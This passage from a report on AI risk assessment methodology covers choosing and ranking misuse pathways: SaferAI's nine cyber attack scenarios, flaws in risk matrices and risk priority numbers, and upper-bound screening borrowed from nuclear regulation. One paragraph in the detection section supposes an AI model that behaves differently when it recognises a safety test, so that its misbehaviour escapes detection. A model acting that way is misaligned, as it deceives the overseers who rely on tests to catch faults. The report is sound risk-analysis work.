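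Chin gives one example per risk and no probabilities. His maps therefore can't be used to rank the risks, but they show which ones are ready for a numerical model and which need more work first.

### Crossing attributes in a grid

Analysts can also use Chin's dimensions to find new candidates. Six of the dimensions have two values and one has three, which makes 2⁶ × 3 = 192 possible profiles. Even if "variable" counts as every value, his six risks cover fewer than a quarter of these profiles. For example, none of the six is specifically a failure of competence. An analyst trying to fill that gap might think of an AI system that misreads electricity demand and blacks out a region.

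This is a form of morphological analysis, a method the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s. The analyst chooses a few attributes, lists the possible values of each, and treats every combination as a candidate until there is a reason to reject it. The resulting grid includes combinations that nobody would have thought to propose, but most of them are useless.

A common shortcut is to check pairs of values before looking at whole combinations. Suppose a grid has five kinds of attacker, 16 kinds of target and seven kinds of attack. That makes 560 combinations but only 227 pairs (5 × 16 + 5 × 7 + 16 × 7). If one kind of attacker could never harm one kind of target, rejecting that pair permanently removes seven combinations at once. A mistake about a pair therefore does more damage than a mistake about a single combination.

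The size of the grid depends heavily on how finely the analyst describes each attribute. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that AI developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague or unstated, which makes their safety tests hard to compare. It proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would commit to a profile before testing a model, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial.

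Separate attributes make it possible to describe a rich group with little skill or a lone expert with no money, neither of which fits on a single scale from weak to strong. But if each of Zhang's attributes had only three levels, there would be 729 kinds of attacker. With 16 targets and seven attacks, that would make 81,648 combinations. This level of detail can work well for specifying one test but be far too much for a list.

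### From 560 combinations to nine

SaferAI used a grid to choose its nine cyber scenarios. The team first decided to measure all harm in dollars. Cyber attacks can also injure people or damage reputations, but a single unit made the scenarios comparable. Dollars suit ransomware better than espionage, because much of the harm from stolen weapon designs is military.

The researchers considered five attributes: the attacker, the target, the type of attack, the attacker's intent and the target's defences. They kept the first three. In their view, the target largely determines the defences, and the attacker and type of attack determine the intent.

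Wherever possible they used existing lists, so that others could repeat the work:

- For attackers, they adapted a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, which grades cyber operations from OC1 to OC5. OC1 covers amateurs with a few days and up to $1,000 to spend. OC5 covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.
- For targets, they began with the American and British governments' lists of critical infrastructure sectors.
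- For types of attack, they began with seven categories from Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), who had analysed more than 12,000 incidents involving AI. The categories include phishing (using deceptive messages to steal information or access) and denial of service (flooding a website with traffic until it stops working).

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say that these lists could produce 560 combinations. They don't show the calculation, but the American list has 16 sectors, and 5 × 16 × 7 is 560.

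Before rejecting any combinations, the researchers merged the 16 sectors on the American list into four groups: businesses with money or valuable data, targets of interest to foreign states, infrastructure that depends on industrial control systems, and transport and emergency services. This reduced the grid from 560 combinations to 140. The groups name only 13 of the sectors. Dams, food and agriculture, and nuclear sites are missing, and the cyber paper doesn't explain why.

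The seven attack categories needed more work. Phishing, for instance, is usually only the first step of an attack, so it doesn't show how the victim loses money. Cybersecurity experts helped the team replace the categories with fuller descriptions, such as ransomware, data theft and the sabotage of industrial equipment. The team then matched attackers with targets and added types of attack to the remaining pairs.

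Murray and colleagues used four rules to narrow the list. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past. They removed unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to give attackers non-negligible uplift, whether by making attacks more successful, allowing more of them, or bringing better-defended targets within reach. Finally, they removed scenarios that were very similar to others.

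The methodology paper gives slightly different rules. It doesn't mention duplicates, and it says the team also looked for scenarios that AI might make possible for the first time. It acknowledges that in practice the selection leaned towards kinds of attack that had happened before.

Four cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds went through the list with the team several times. The result was these nine scenarios:

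| Scenario | Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Invoice fraud | OC1: a lone amateur | Small and medium-sized businesses, regional banks | Deceptive emails, then changed payment details on a real invoice |
| 2. Data theft | OC2: one to three people with about $10,000 | Smaller organisations with sensitive data, such as clinics and law firms | Bought passwords, then a threat to publish stolen data |
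| 3. Selling access | OC2: one to three people with about $10,000 | Small and medium-sized businesses | Emails that install password-stealing software; other criminals buy the passwords |
| 4. Denial of service | OC3: a professional group with up to $1 million | Banks, shops, telecoms and internet companies | A flood of traffic lasting hours or days, sometimes with a ransom demand |
| 5. Ransomware, smaller company | OC3: about ten people with about $1 million | A company with 75–250 employees | A flaw in a web application, then theft and encryption of data |
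| 6. Ransomware, large company | OC3: about ten people with about $1 million | A company with many hundreds to a few thousand employees | The same |
| 7. Power cut, smaller utility | OC4: a leading cyber institution | An electricity distributor with about 500,000 customers | A move from office computers to control systems, then sabotage |
| 8. Power cut, large utility | OC4: a leading cyber institution | A utility with 7–9 million customers | The same |
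| 9. Espionage | OC5: a leading state's top cyber unit | A large aerospace and weapons company | Malicious software that keeps rewriting itself, used to steal designs |

Scenarios 5 and 6 differ only in the size of the target, and so do 7 and 8. Size wasn't one of the grid's attributes, so the nine scenarios come from seven combinations. The team split two of those combinations by size to find out whether AI helps attackers move up to larger, better-defended victims. The ransomware group hopes for about $100,000 from the smaller company and about $1 million from the large one.

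The ransomware models gave no clear sign of such a move. AI increased the number of groups attacking smaller companies but had little effect on the number attacking large ones. The results for the utilities were mixed. More capable AI drew relatively more attackers to the large utility, but the number of successful attacks grew less there than at the smaller one. The researchers concluded that they may need to model the effect more directly.

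### How well did the selection work?

The rule about uplift is the easiest to check, because the finished models estimate uplift. Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with a world in which attackers had the best AI of late 2025, which could solve 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a test of hacking skill. The estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most for invoice fraud, and fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies.

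Those two results may reflect the estimates more than the selection. Eight of the nine models rely on simulated experts. In the espionage scenario, the simulated experts predicted that current AI tools would mislead or hinder skilled attackers, and they lowered the expected ransom from large companies for similar reasons. That would be surprising for espionage, given Anthropic's 2025 report, cited in the cyber paper, on what the company called the first reported AI-orchestrated espionage campaign.

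The simulated experts also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline did, and this can lower an average by itself. For quantities such as the size of a ransom, the models use a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose the baseline has a best guess of $100,000 and a range from $50,000 to $1 million. The mean is about $242,000. Now suppose a simulated expert thinks that AI will raise the ransom, and gives a best guess of $120,000 with a range from $80,000 to $200,000. The mean falls to about $127,000. The best guess rose by a fifth, but the model would report that AI had nearly halved the ransom. (These figures are invented, and treat the lowest and highest values as the ends of the distribution.)

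The team could also reasonably have chosen a scenario because it expected AI to help later. When the researchers modelled a more capable AI that could solve every task in their two tests, the estimated risks rose above the late-2025 level. AI has improved a great deal since then, so those higher estimates are probably closer to the present situation, although they assume that attackers can get around any safeguards.

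Even so, finding uplift in seven of the nine scenarios is weak evidence that the rule worked. AI may help with most kinds of cyber attack, in which case almost any selection would have done well. If AI gave uplift in 80% of all combinations, nine chosen at random would include at least seven with uplift about 74% of the time. The test is also partly circular, because the team chose scenarios in which it expected AI to help, then relied mostly on a language model's estimates of how much it would.

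A more basic weakness of the rule is that a noticeable uplift isn't always a large one. Suppose one type of attack costs victims $10 billion a year and AI raises that by 5%, while another costs $20 million and AI triples it. AI adds $500 million to the first and only $40 million to the second, even though the second increase stands out far more. None of the four rules includes the size of the harm, although the researchers say they looked for attack types that were both common and damaging.

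The realism rule can also work against the purpose of the exercise, because one of the main worries about AI is that it will let people do things they can't do now. Hobbyists generally can't attack critical infrastructure today, which is a good reason to leave them out of a forecast for a world without AI, but AI could change that. Such scenarios are hard to model with SaferAI's method, which multiplies a baseline that is zero if nobody currently attempts the attack. That difficulty is a reason to model them differently rather than to rule them out as unrealistic.

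The final selection is narrower than the table makes it look. Five levels of attacker and four groups of targets make 20 combinations, but the nine scenarios cover only five of them. No level of attacker appears with more than one group of targets, and no scenario involves transport or emergency services. Murray and colleagues found no clear link between the attackers' skill and the amount of uplift, and suggest that differences in targets and methods may be part of the reason. With this selection, they can't separate the effect of skill from the effects of those differences. A few pairs of scenarios that changed the attacker but kept the target the same would have helped, as similar pairs did for target size.

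The team also narrowed the scenarios as it built them. Sabotage of critical infrastructure became an attack on an American electricity company, which in the smaller version begins with a flaw in one brand of firewall. The researchers say they often had to reduce the scope this way to make their estimates more accurate. An analyst who uses one of these models to represent its whole group therefore has to explain why a water company or a chemical plant would face a similar risk.

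Neither paper's account of the selection gives scores or upper bounds for the rejected combinations, or the number that each rule removed. The researchers don't define "non-negligible" uplift, or say where the four experts disagreed or what they changed. Someone repeating the selection from the same lists could therefore end up with a different nine.

Recording the rule that removed each combination, with a sentence of explanation, would have taken a few days and a spreadsheet with 140 rows. Outsiders could then dispute specific decisions. The record would also help the team when AI improves, since combinations removed for lack of uplift might deserve another look, while those removed as duplicates would still be redundant.

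The team could also test a random sample of the rejected combinations, using simulated experts to keep the cost down. If 20 of them all turned out smaller than the smallest of the nine scenarios, the team could be 95% confident only that fewer than 14% of all the rejects were larger. About 17 of the roughly 130 rejects could therefore still be larger. But a single larger one in the sample would show that the rules had made a mistake.

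SaferAI tested one of its expert reviewers by secretly falsifying three of the 12 probabilities in a baseline model, along with the reasons for them. Murray and colleagues report that the expert objected to all three. SaferAI could test its selection of scenarios in the same way, by deleting an important one from the draft list before showing it to the experts, because people who review a finished list may overlook what is missing. If none of the four experts pointed out the missing scenario, their approval of the other nine would be poor evidence that the list was complete.

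## How do rough scores rank pathways, and when do they rank them wrongly?

Analysts usually rank candidate pathways by scoring them. Experts rate each pathway on a few simple scales, such as how likely it is and how bad it would be, and a rule turns the ratings into a priority. This takes minutes per pathway instead of weeks. But scoring can rank a small risk above a large one, and some popular rules do this even when the experts' judgments are correct.

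### Three scoring tools

The best-known tool is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, usually shown as a colour from green to red. An expert who thinks an attack is "unlikely" but "severe" reads the rating from the cell where the two meet. Touzet and colleagues call such methods semi-quantitative when the categories have numbers attached, and give the UK's National Risk Register as an example.

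The risk priority number comes from failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of a product could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often it happens) and for detection, where 10 means that tests would almost certainly miss it. They multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number and start with the failures that have the highest numbers.

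Suppose a company scores two failures of its AI office assistant by multiplying severity, occurrence and detection. Leaking the customer database gets 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 4 for detection, for a total of 72. Putting the wrong time in meeting invitations gets 3, 6 and 5, for a total of 90. The company would therefore deal with the wrong meeting times before the database leak.

Wisakanto and colleagues use bands that mostly rise by orders of magnitude. Their assessors choose one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. They also choose one of nine likelihood levels, the highest covering odds from 1:1 to 1:10 and the lowest covering anything rarer than one in a trillion. Assessors can estimate a pathway's likelihood by multiplying the chances of its steps, as in the ransomware example.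 A table converts each of the 54 combinations of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9.

### Filtering a long list in stages

An analyst can combine rough scoring with detailed modelling. In Risk Filtering, Ranking and Management, a procedure that Yacov Haimes, Stan Kaplan and James Lambert published in 2002, analysts spend more effort on each scenario as the list gets shorter. *A Risk Assessment Methodology for Critical Transportation Infrastructure* (Haimes, Lambert and colleagues, 2002) applied the procedure's eight phases to roads and bridges in Virginia.

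Lamm (2001), in *Assessing and Managing Risks to Information Assurance*, a thesis that Haimes supervised, worked through the procedure for an imaginary army exercise with new communications equipment. Lamm invented the data, but his example shows how quickly the list can shrink:

| Phase | What the analyst does | Scenarios left in Lamm's example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Looks at the system from several perspectives and lists what could go wrong | 92 |
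| II | Drops scenarios outside the decision-maker's responsibilities or time frame | 50 |
| III | Rates likelihood and effect in words, then drops the lower ratings on a matrix | 21 |
| IV | Rates the rest against the system's defences, such as how hard they are to detect or reverse | 21 |
| V | Replaces the likelihood words with probabilities and filters again | 7 |
| VI | Compares ways of reducing the remaining risks | – |
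| VII | Checks the planned measures against the scenarios dropped earlier | – |
| VIII | Revises the list and the method with experience | – |

However, a scenario dropped early never gets the more careful look. If each of the three filters wrongly removed 10% of the important scenarios that reached it, the analyst would lose 27% of them. Phase VII offers some protection if the analyst has kept a record of the dropped scenarios, as Lamm's imaginary team does.

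Phase II can remove a scenario because the harm falls on someone else. Haimes and colleagues were working for Virginia's transportation department, so they recorded the bombing of a power facility as a failure of traffic signals. They rated it "partial failure", and Phase III removed it. An AI developer who counted only the harm to its own business could drop a serious public risk in the same way.

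Which risks remain after Phase III depends heavily on how someone has coloured a few cells of the matrix. Haimes and colleagues' written definitions class severe consequences with a low likelihood as a moderate risk, and their filter removes moderate risks. Those definitions would remove a major car bombing rated "unlikely", but their example matrix keeps it because it would cause loss of life.

The categories are also broad. In Phase III, the bombing is in the same "loss of life" row as road accidents in heavy rain. Phase V separates the two by splitting that row by the number of deaths, but its lowest likelihood band covers everything below 1%. Disasters with a one-in-200 chance and a one-in-a-million chance fall in the same band, although the first is 5,000 times as likely. Many of the AI catastrophes that worry analysts most would fall in this band.

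Lamm's example rates scenarios first in words and later in numbers. In Phase III, four scenarios were rated "extremely high" risks: poor leadership, poor situational awareness, poor risk assessment and failures of the information networks. Only poor situational awareness remained after Phase V. Poor leadership, for instance, was first rated "likely" to cause loss of life, then given a 15% chance of causing a partial loss of capability. An analyst who had stopped at Phase III might therefore have built full models of the wrong scenarios. The data are invented, however, so they can't show how often word and number ratings disagree in practice.

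Lamm also applied his own matrix inconsistently. Three scenarios in Phase V each had a 5% chance of causing the mission to fail. He rated two of them moderate and dropped them, but rated the third, the loss of command posts, high and kept it. He dropped poor risk assessment, which had a 10% chance of the same effect, but kept computer viruses, which had a 7% chance. Wisakanto and colleagues' workbook avoids such errors by looking up the risk level automatically.

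### How a matrix reverses a ranking

A matrix can also get the order wrong when everyone uses it correctly. Take two pathways and a matrix with tenfold bands:

| | Pathway A | Pathway B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 9% | 11% |
| Likelihood band | 1–10% | 10–100% |
| Loss if it happens | $900 million | $110 million |
| Severity band | $100 million–$1 billion | $100 million–$1 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $81 million | $12.1 million |

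The matrix ranks B first because B is in a higher likelihood band and the same severity band. But A's expected loss is almost seven times as large. The matrix gets the order wrong because it ignores where a pathway falls within each band. B's likelihood is just over the 10% line, while A is near the top of both its bands.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found mathematically that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, which Cox calls range compression, and can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

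How often a matrix ranks pathways wrongly depends on its design. Suppose both scales have tenfold bands, and the analyst numbers the bands and adds the two numbers for each pathway. If two pathways have the same total, the matrix doesn't show which is worse, even though one may be nearly 100 times as risky as the other. If their totals differ by two or more, the order is always right.

If two pathways' totals differ by one, the order is wrong when their positions within the bands favor the lower-scoring pathway by more than a factor of ten. Each pathway has two positions, and each position is a random number between 0 and 1. The chance of a wrong order equals the chance that four such numbers add up to less than 1, which is 1 in 24.

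On a five-by-five matrix with pathways spread evenly over the cells, about 14% of pairs would tie and only about 1% would be in the wrong order. This is far better than Cox's figure suggests, but Cox's figure counts only the pairs that a matrix can order with certainty, and these percentages assume that experts always choose the right band and that the analyst keeps all nine possible totals. Many matrices reduce the totals to three colours, so at least a third of random pairs must share a colour, and ties become a much bigger problem than reversals. If 40 pathways are red and the budget covers three models, the analyst must still choose three of the 40.

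Real pathways are unlikely to be spread evenly over the cells, either. Cox showed that when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that choosing at random would give better decisions. Consider a matrix with only four cells, which divides likelihood at 50% and losses at $500 million:

| Chance per year | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
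| 65% | $100 million | Medium (likely, minor) | $65 million |
| 40% | $350 million | Low (unlikely, minor) | $140 million |
| 15% | $600 million | Medium (unlikely, major) | $90 million |

The only pathway rated low has the largest expected loss. Across the three pathways, the chance falls by ten percentage points for every extra $100 million of loss. Any pathway that follows this pattern and falls in the "low" cell would have a larger expected loss than any that follows it and falls in a "medium" cell.

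The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that such patterns are quite common because many lists mix frequent small risks with rare large ones. AI misuse probably follows the same pattern, ranging from frequent, small invoice frauds to rare, destructive computer worms. A finer matrix would avoid the extreme result above, but many pathways would still lie along the diagonal from "frequent and mild" to "rare and severe", where they often get the same rating.

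Cox also proposed rules for colouring a matrix. As summarised in Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009), every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one, equal risks should have the same colour as far as possible, and a small change in likelihood or impact should never turn red into green. But according to JPT, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' magazine, most of the papers examined in one review had coloured their matrices inconsistently, and some red cells were less risky than yellow ones.

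Experts may also disagree about which cell a pathway belongs in, even when they agree on the facts. Suppose a computer worm, if released, has a 90% chance of causing $10 million in damage and a 10% chance of causing $10 billion. An expert who rates the most likely outcome will choose the $10 million band, one who rates the average damage will choose the $1 billion band, and one who rates the worst case will choose the $10 billion band. Cox warned that users can give opposite ratings to the same risk for this kind of reason.

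Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors enter one scenario at several combinations of severity and likelihood. The worm would appear twice, once as a fairly likely $10 million loss and once as a less likely $10 billion loss. The assessment would then include the rare disaster, and the experts wouldn't have to agree on which outcome to rate.

### Why multiplying ranks has no fixed meaning

The numbers on most scoring scales are ordinal, so they show only order. A severity of 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Lamm notes in his thesis that adding or subtracting such numbers is meaningless, and so is multiplying them.

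Ranking pathways by likelihood times severity can give an arbitrary order if the numbers assigned to the levels are arbitrary. Suppose one pathway scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, and another scores 2 and 3. The products are 5 and 6, so the second pathway ranks higher. If the five levels on each scale are relabeled 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the products become 16 and 8, and the first pathway ranks higher, even though the experts' judgments haven't changed.

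If each level stands for a tenfold increase, the first pathway is one tenth as likely as the second but 100 times as severe, so its expected loss is ten times as large. The analyst should add the levels, because they work like exponents. The totals are 6 and 5, which is the right order. Multiplying the scores put the smaller risk first.

The risk priority number has this problem with each of the three scores it multiplies. Raising severity from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 11%, even though the step from "serious" to "catastrophic" probably matters most. The products run from 1 to 1,000 but can take only 120 different values, so unrelated failures often tie. In 2019, a joint handbook from the American and German car industries replaced the risk priority number with a lookup table that puts severity first.

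### The trouble with scoring detection

Detection scores need particular care in AI. If a pathway's likelihood already includes the chance that a defence fails, a separate detection score counts that chance twice. Detection scores also compress large differences. If a score of 1 means that tests miss one fault in 10,000 and a 10 means that they miss nearly all of them, the miss rate differs about 10,000-fold, but the product of the scores changes only tenfold.

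Factory engineers can estimate a detection rate by putting known faults through an inspection, but attackers, unlike faulty parts, can adapt to get past a check. Suppose an email filter blocks 95% of fraudulent messages. If a criminal can try 20 versions of a message, and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through. The right score depends on how many versions the criminal can try, which a test on a fixed set of messages doesn't measure.

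An AI model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a safety test catches misbehaviour 90% of the time in models that don't recognise the test, and 10% of the time in models that do. The chance of missing the misbehaviour is then either 10% or 90%, a ninefold difference, and the analyst may not know which figure applies. Averaging the two would hide this uncertainty, so the analyst would do better to treat them as separate scenarios and estimate how likely the model is to recognise the test.

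Even a model that isn't concealing anything can behave differently once people start using it. Touzet and colleagues doubt that observing a model's outputs in a laboratory can establish with certainty how it will behave elsewhere. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system may start to fail in ways nobody anticipated, so its failure rate can change over time. A detection score should therefore include a date and a description of the test behind it.

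Haimes and colleagues handle detection more cautiously. "Undetectability" is one of 11 criteria in Phase IV, and experts rate it high, medium or low without multiplying it by anything. They rated it high for the car bombing, because a bomb is easy to hide on an open road, and low for heavy rain. The rating helps the analyst see where the defences are weak but doesn't remove any scenarios from the list.

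### When scores are good enough, and how to improve them

The main argument for scores is speed. An expert who took a minute over each rating could score all 1,725 entries in the MIT repository for likelihood and severity in about 58 hours. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises matrices but acknowledges that they are simple to use, that people grasp the traffic-light colours intuitively, and that practitioners value them when there is little or no data. A shared scale also helps specialists from different fields debate a risk, and the reasons they give can be more useful than the final rating.

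Exact numbers also encourage quantitative bias, while a band such as "between one in 1,000 and one in 100" shows the uncertainty. Wisakanto and colleagues chose broad bands partly for this reason. For some harms, such as a loss of public trust, a dollar figure might be mostly guesswork.

These are good arguments for rough estimates, but not for vague ones. An expert who can choose between "seldom" and "occasional" can usually choose between 1–2% and 2–10% just as quickly. Numerical bands give everyone the same definition and let the analyst combine likelihood and severity in a way that has a fixed meaning. Anyone who wants a coloured chart can still make one from the numbers.

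There is little evidence about how much these problems matter in practice. Cox noted in 2008 that little rigorous research had tested whether matrices improve decisions. A small test for AI would be easy to run. Cybersecurity experts who haven't seen SaferAI's results could place its nine scenarios on a matrix, and SaferAI could compare their ranking with the one from its finished models. The test couldn't support strong conclusions, because there are only nine scenarios and the models are imperfect, but it would show whether the two methods choose similar pathways.

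Analysts can fix some of the known faults. They can prevent the worst range compression by using scales that rise by factors of ten and extend far enough to separate rare events. Wisakanto and colleagues' likelihood scale extends to one in a trillion, but some of its bands must be wider than tenfold because seven bands cover the 11 factors of ten between one in ten and one in a trillion. Where many pathways tie near the cut-off, analysts can divide the bands there more finely.

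Experts should also score independently before they discuss anything. If the most senior person speaks first, the others may adjust their answers to match, and the analyst will mistake deference for agreement. In Wisakanto and colleagues' procedure, assessors first make their own estimates, then compare their assumptions if the estimates differ widely. They don't have to agree.

The procedure then takes the highest of the revised estimates to avoid underestimating the risk. This is sensible for a safety decision but can distort a ranking, since a pathway could move up the list just because more people scored it. If experts' errors are independent and typically about threefold, the highest of five estimates will typically be about 3.6 times too high, and the highest of two about 1.9 times. The median is fairer for ranking, with a note of any pathway that one expert rated much higher than the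 others.

The workbook also gives each group of scenarios the level of its worst scenario. A group of 100 scenarios, each with an expected loss of $1 million, would therefore get the same level as a group with only one such scenario. If a single model could cover the whole group, the analyst should add up the expected losses before comparing the group with other candidates.

Experts can also give ranges instead of single scores. For pathway A in the earlier example, they might give a probability of 5–15% and a loss of $500 million to $1.5 billion. Multiplying the two low ends, then the two high ends, gives an expected loss of $25 million to $225 million. For pathway B, a probability of 5–20% and a loss of $50 million to $200 million give an expected loss of $2.5 million to $40 million. The ranges overlap slightly, so B could still be the larger risk, but A is clearly the better candidate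 for a full model, even though the matrix ranked B higher.

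## When is it safe to leave a pathway unquantified?

An analyst can leave a pathway out of the full models without knowing its true risk if the top of the pathway's rough range is low enough. This is called screening by upper bound. An upper bound is a deliberately high estimate that the true risk is very unlikely to exceed, so it gives a figure for how much risk the analyst may be leaving out, which a ranking does not.

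### Adding up what is left out

Expected losses add up even when pathways are connected. If two kinds of attack cost an average of $3 million and $2 million a year, together they cost an average of $5 million a year, whether or not they tend to strike in the same years. The total expected loss from the listed pathways that an analyst leaves out is therefore at most the sum of the upper bounds on their expected losses.

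Suppose an analyst has rough ranges for six pathways and a budget for three full models. The figures are invented, in millions of dollars of expected loss per year:

| Pathway | Low | High | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 2,000 | 632 |
| B | 100 | 900 | 300 |
| C | 20 | 300 | 77 |
| D | 5 | 40 | 14 |
| E | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| F | 0.1 | 500 | 7 |

The geometric midpoint is the square root of the product of the low and high figures, a common way to summarise a range that spans several factors of ten. Ranking by midpoint selects A, B and C. D, E and F could then cost up to 40 + 10 + 500 = $550 million a year. Almost all of that comes from F, which ranks fifth. If the analyst models A, B and F instead, the upper bounds on C, D and E add up to $350 million.

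Choosing the pathways with the highest upper bounds always leaves the smallest possible sum unquantified, but it can waste a model on a pathway whose upper bound is high only because nobody has studied it. The top of F's range is 5,000 times the bottom, so it may be better to start with a short study, such as a few days spent finding out how many organisations use the software that F exploits. If the study lowers F's upper bound to $30 million, the analyst can keep A, B and C, leaving at most $80 million unquantified. If it doesn't lower the bound, the analyst has a good reason to model F in place of C.

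Adding the bounds works only if each loss belongs to exactly one pathway. Suppose criminals use stolen passwords to change the bank details on an invoice. If the analyst counts the loss under both data theft and invoice fraud, the sum is too high, which is safe but may lead the analyst to build an unnecessary model. A worse error occurs if each pathway's expert assumes the other pathway covers the case, because then neither bound includes the loss. The sum also leaves out any pathway that nobody listed. This is why reactor designers start looking for possible accidents with a blank sheet of paper under the NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026).

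The bounds can also be wrong. If each of three bounds has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 15%. With 100 unquantified pathways, the same 5% chance for each bound, and independent errors, at least one bound is almost certainly too low. The total may still be high enough, because most of the other bounds will be too high, but a single bound that is far too low could make the total too low as well. To be 95% sure that all 100 bounds hold, whether or not the errors are independent, the analyst needs to be 99.95% sure of each.

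### How nuclear engineers set a cut-off

Nuclear engineers have numerical rules for this. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) gives three grounds for dropping a hazard, such as a flood or a nearby explosion, from the detailed analysis:

- The hazard meets the criteria in the NRC's standard plan for reviewing reactor designs.
- The hazard the plant was designed to withstand occurs less than 10 times per million years, and has less than a 10% chance of damaging the core when it does.
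- The hazard causes core damage less than once per million reactor-years.

The second and third grounds require a "demonstrably conservative" analysis, one that clearly errs toward overstating the risk. The two grounds are also consistent, since 10% of 10 is 1.

The figure of one per million was chosen because it is small next to the total. *Screening of Other External Hazards* (Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is 1% of 100 per million reactor-years, the highest total at which plant owners can still use risk estimates to justify voluntary changes.

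But the cut-off applies to one hazard at a time. A hundred hazards just below it would use up almost all of the 100 per million reactor-years. Even five could exceed the total for internal accidents at Peach Bottom, which was 4.5 per million reactor-years in the 1990 study. The NRC therefore has several safeguards against excluding many small risks that add up to a large one.

In a fire analysis, engineers divide a nuclear plant into areas and estimate the risk from a fire in each. When an area's estimate is low enough, they stop refining it, but the NRC requires them to keep it in the plant's total risk. They can also drop an area without estimating its risk if they can show on qualitative grounds that it is unimportant. Engineers reconsider both kinds of area when they analyze fires that spread between areas.

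A similar rule applies to large fault trees, which can have millions of minimal cut sets. Software ignores combinations of failures whose frequency is below a cut-off, and the analyst has to set the cut-off low enough that lowering it further hardly changes the total. An AI risk analyst could use the same test. If halving the cut-off for a list of pathways raises the estimated total by a fifth, the original cut-off was too high.

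The NRC's fire guidance is stricter about the worst outcomes. Engineers shouldn't drop equipment from the analysis early if one fire-induced failure could lead directly to core damage, or if a few related failures could cause both core damage and a large early release of radioactive material. They should look more closely at any such event that might happen more than once in 10 million years, a tenth of the usual cut-off frequency. AI analysts could do the same by using a lower cut-off for pathways that could kill many people than for those that only cost money.

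The cut-off also has to fall as plants become safer. The AP1000, a recent Westinghouse design, has an estimated 0.4 core-damage accidents from internal causes per million reactor-years. A hazard that caused 0.9 would fall below the usual cut-off and go unquantified, even though it caused more than twice as many accidents as all internal causes combined. The NRC therefore wants the cut-off adjusted for low-risk designs, and Fiely and colleagues, who work for Westinghouse, take the adjusted cut-off to be 0.01.

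At that level, even meteorites are hard to rule out. Fiely and colleagues divided them into 17 size classes and estimated how often each would produce damaging winds or a direct hit at a given site. Cautiously assuming that every such impact damages the core, they got a total more than six times the new cut-off. Sixteen of the classes were each below the cut-off but together added up to more than three times it, so anyone who screened each class separately would have discarded all sixteen. The same can happen with AI pathways, since an analyst can get almost any risk under a cut-off by splitting it into enough scenarios.

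A better rule for AI is to limit the total expected loss left outside the models, say to $100 million a year. The analyst drops pathways in order, starting with the smallest upper bound, and stops when the next one would push the total over the limit. In the example, after the study of F, the running total is $10 million with E, $40 million with F and $80 million with D. Adding C would bring it to $380 million, so C needs a model. Splitting a pathway makes no difference under this rule if the bounds on the parts add up to the bound on the whole.

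Fiely and colleagues object that the extra work on safer plants does little for the public. The same meteorite threatens an old reactor and a new one, and if it were big enough to devastate a continent, the reactor's contribution to the harm would be almost irrelevant. They suggest ignoring meteorites that large and setting the cut-off at about 1% of the risk from all hazards, not just internal accidents. The objection is partly right, although a reactor maker has an interest in lighter analysis. A cut-off tied to a plant's own risk is useful for finding what dominates that risk, but someone who wants to know whether the plant is safe enough can reasonably use a fixed cut-off, however low the rest of the risk is.

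### Starting with the worst assumptions

Chemical regulators often assess risks in tiers. In the first tier, they make simple, deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They stop if the chemical passes, and otherwise collect better data and assess it again.

For pesticides in food, for example, US regulators typically assume in the first tier that farmers treat all of every crop on which they may use the pesticide, and that the food carries the highest legal residue. Suppose the resulting intake is four times the dose judged safe. In the next tier, measurements show that real residues average a tenth of the legal maximum, so the estimate falls to 0.4 times that dose. The pesticide passes without the regulator having to find out exactly how much of it people eat.

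The NRC handles faults in plants' fire protection similarly. If a fault meets a simple criterion for very low risk, the analysis ends. Otherwise, it moves to a second phase.

Chemical regulators also face small risks that add up. Ten chemicals, each at 0.2 of its safe dose, all pass individually. But if they harm the body in the same way, regulators often add the fractions, and the mixture fails because the total is 2, above the limit of 1.

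The tiers work because pessimistic assumptions can show that a chemical is safe but not that it is dangerous. A first-tier result of 4 shows only that the regulator needs better data. A high upper bound on an AI pathway likewise shows only that better data is needed, so analysts should be careful about reading it as an estimate. In *Characterizing Fire PRA Quantitative Models*, Saunders and Burns warn that limited data and methods may have built conservative bias into nuclear fire studies, and they tested how much this affected the total risk and its leading contributors. If a biology team makes worst-case assumptions and a cyber team makes realistic ones, biology could rank first for that reason alone.

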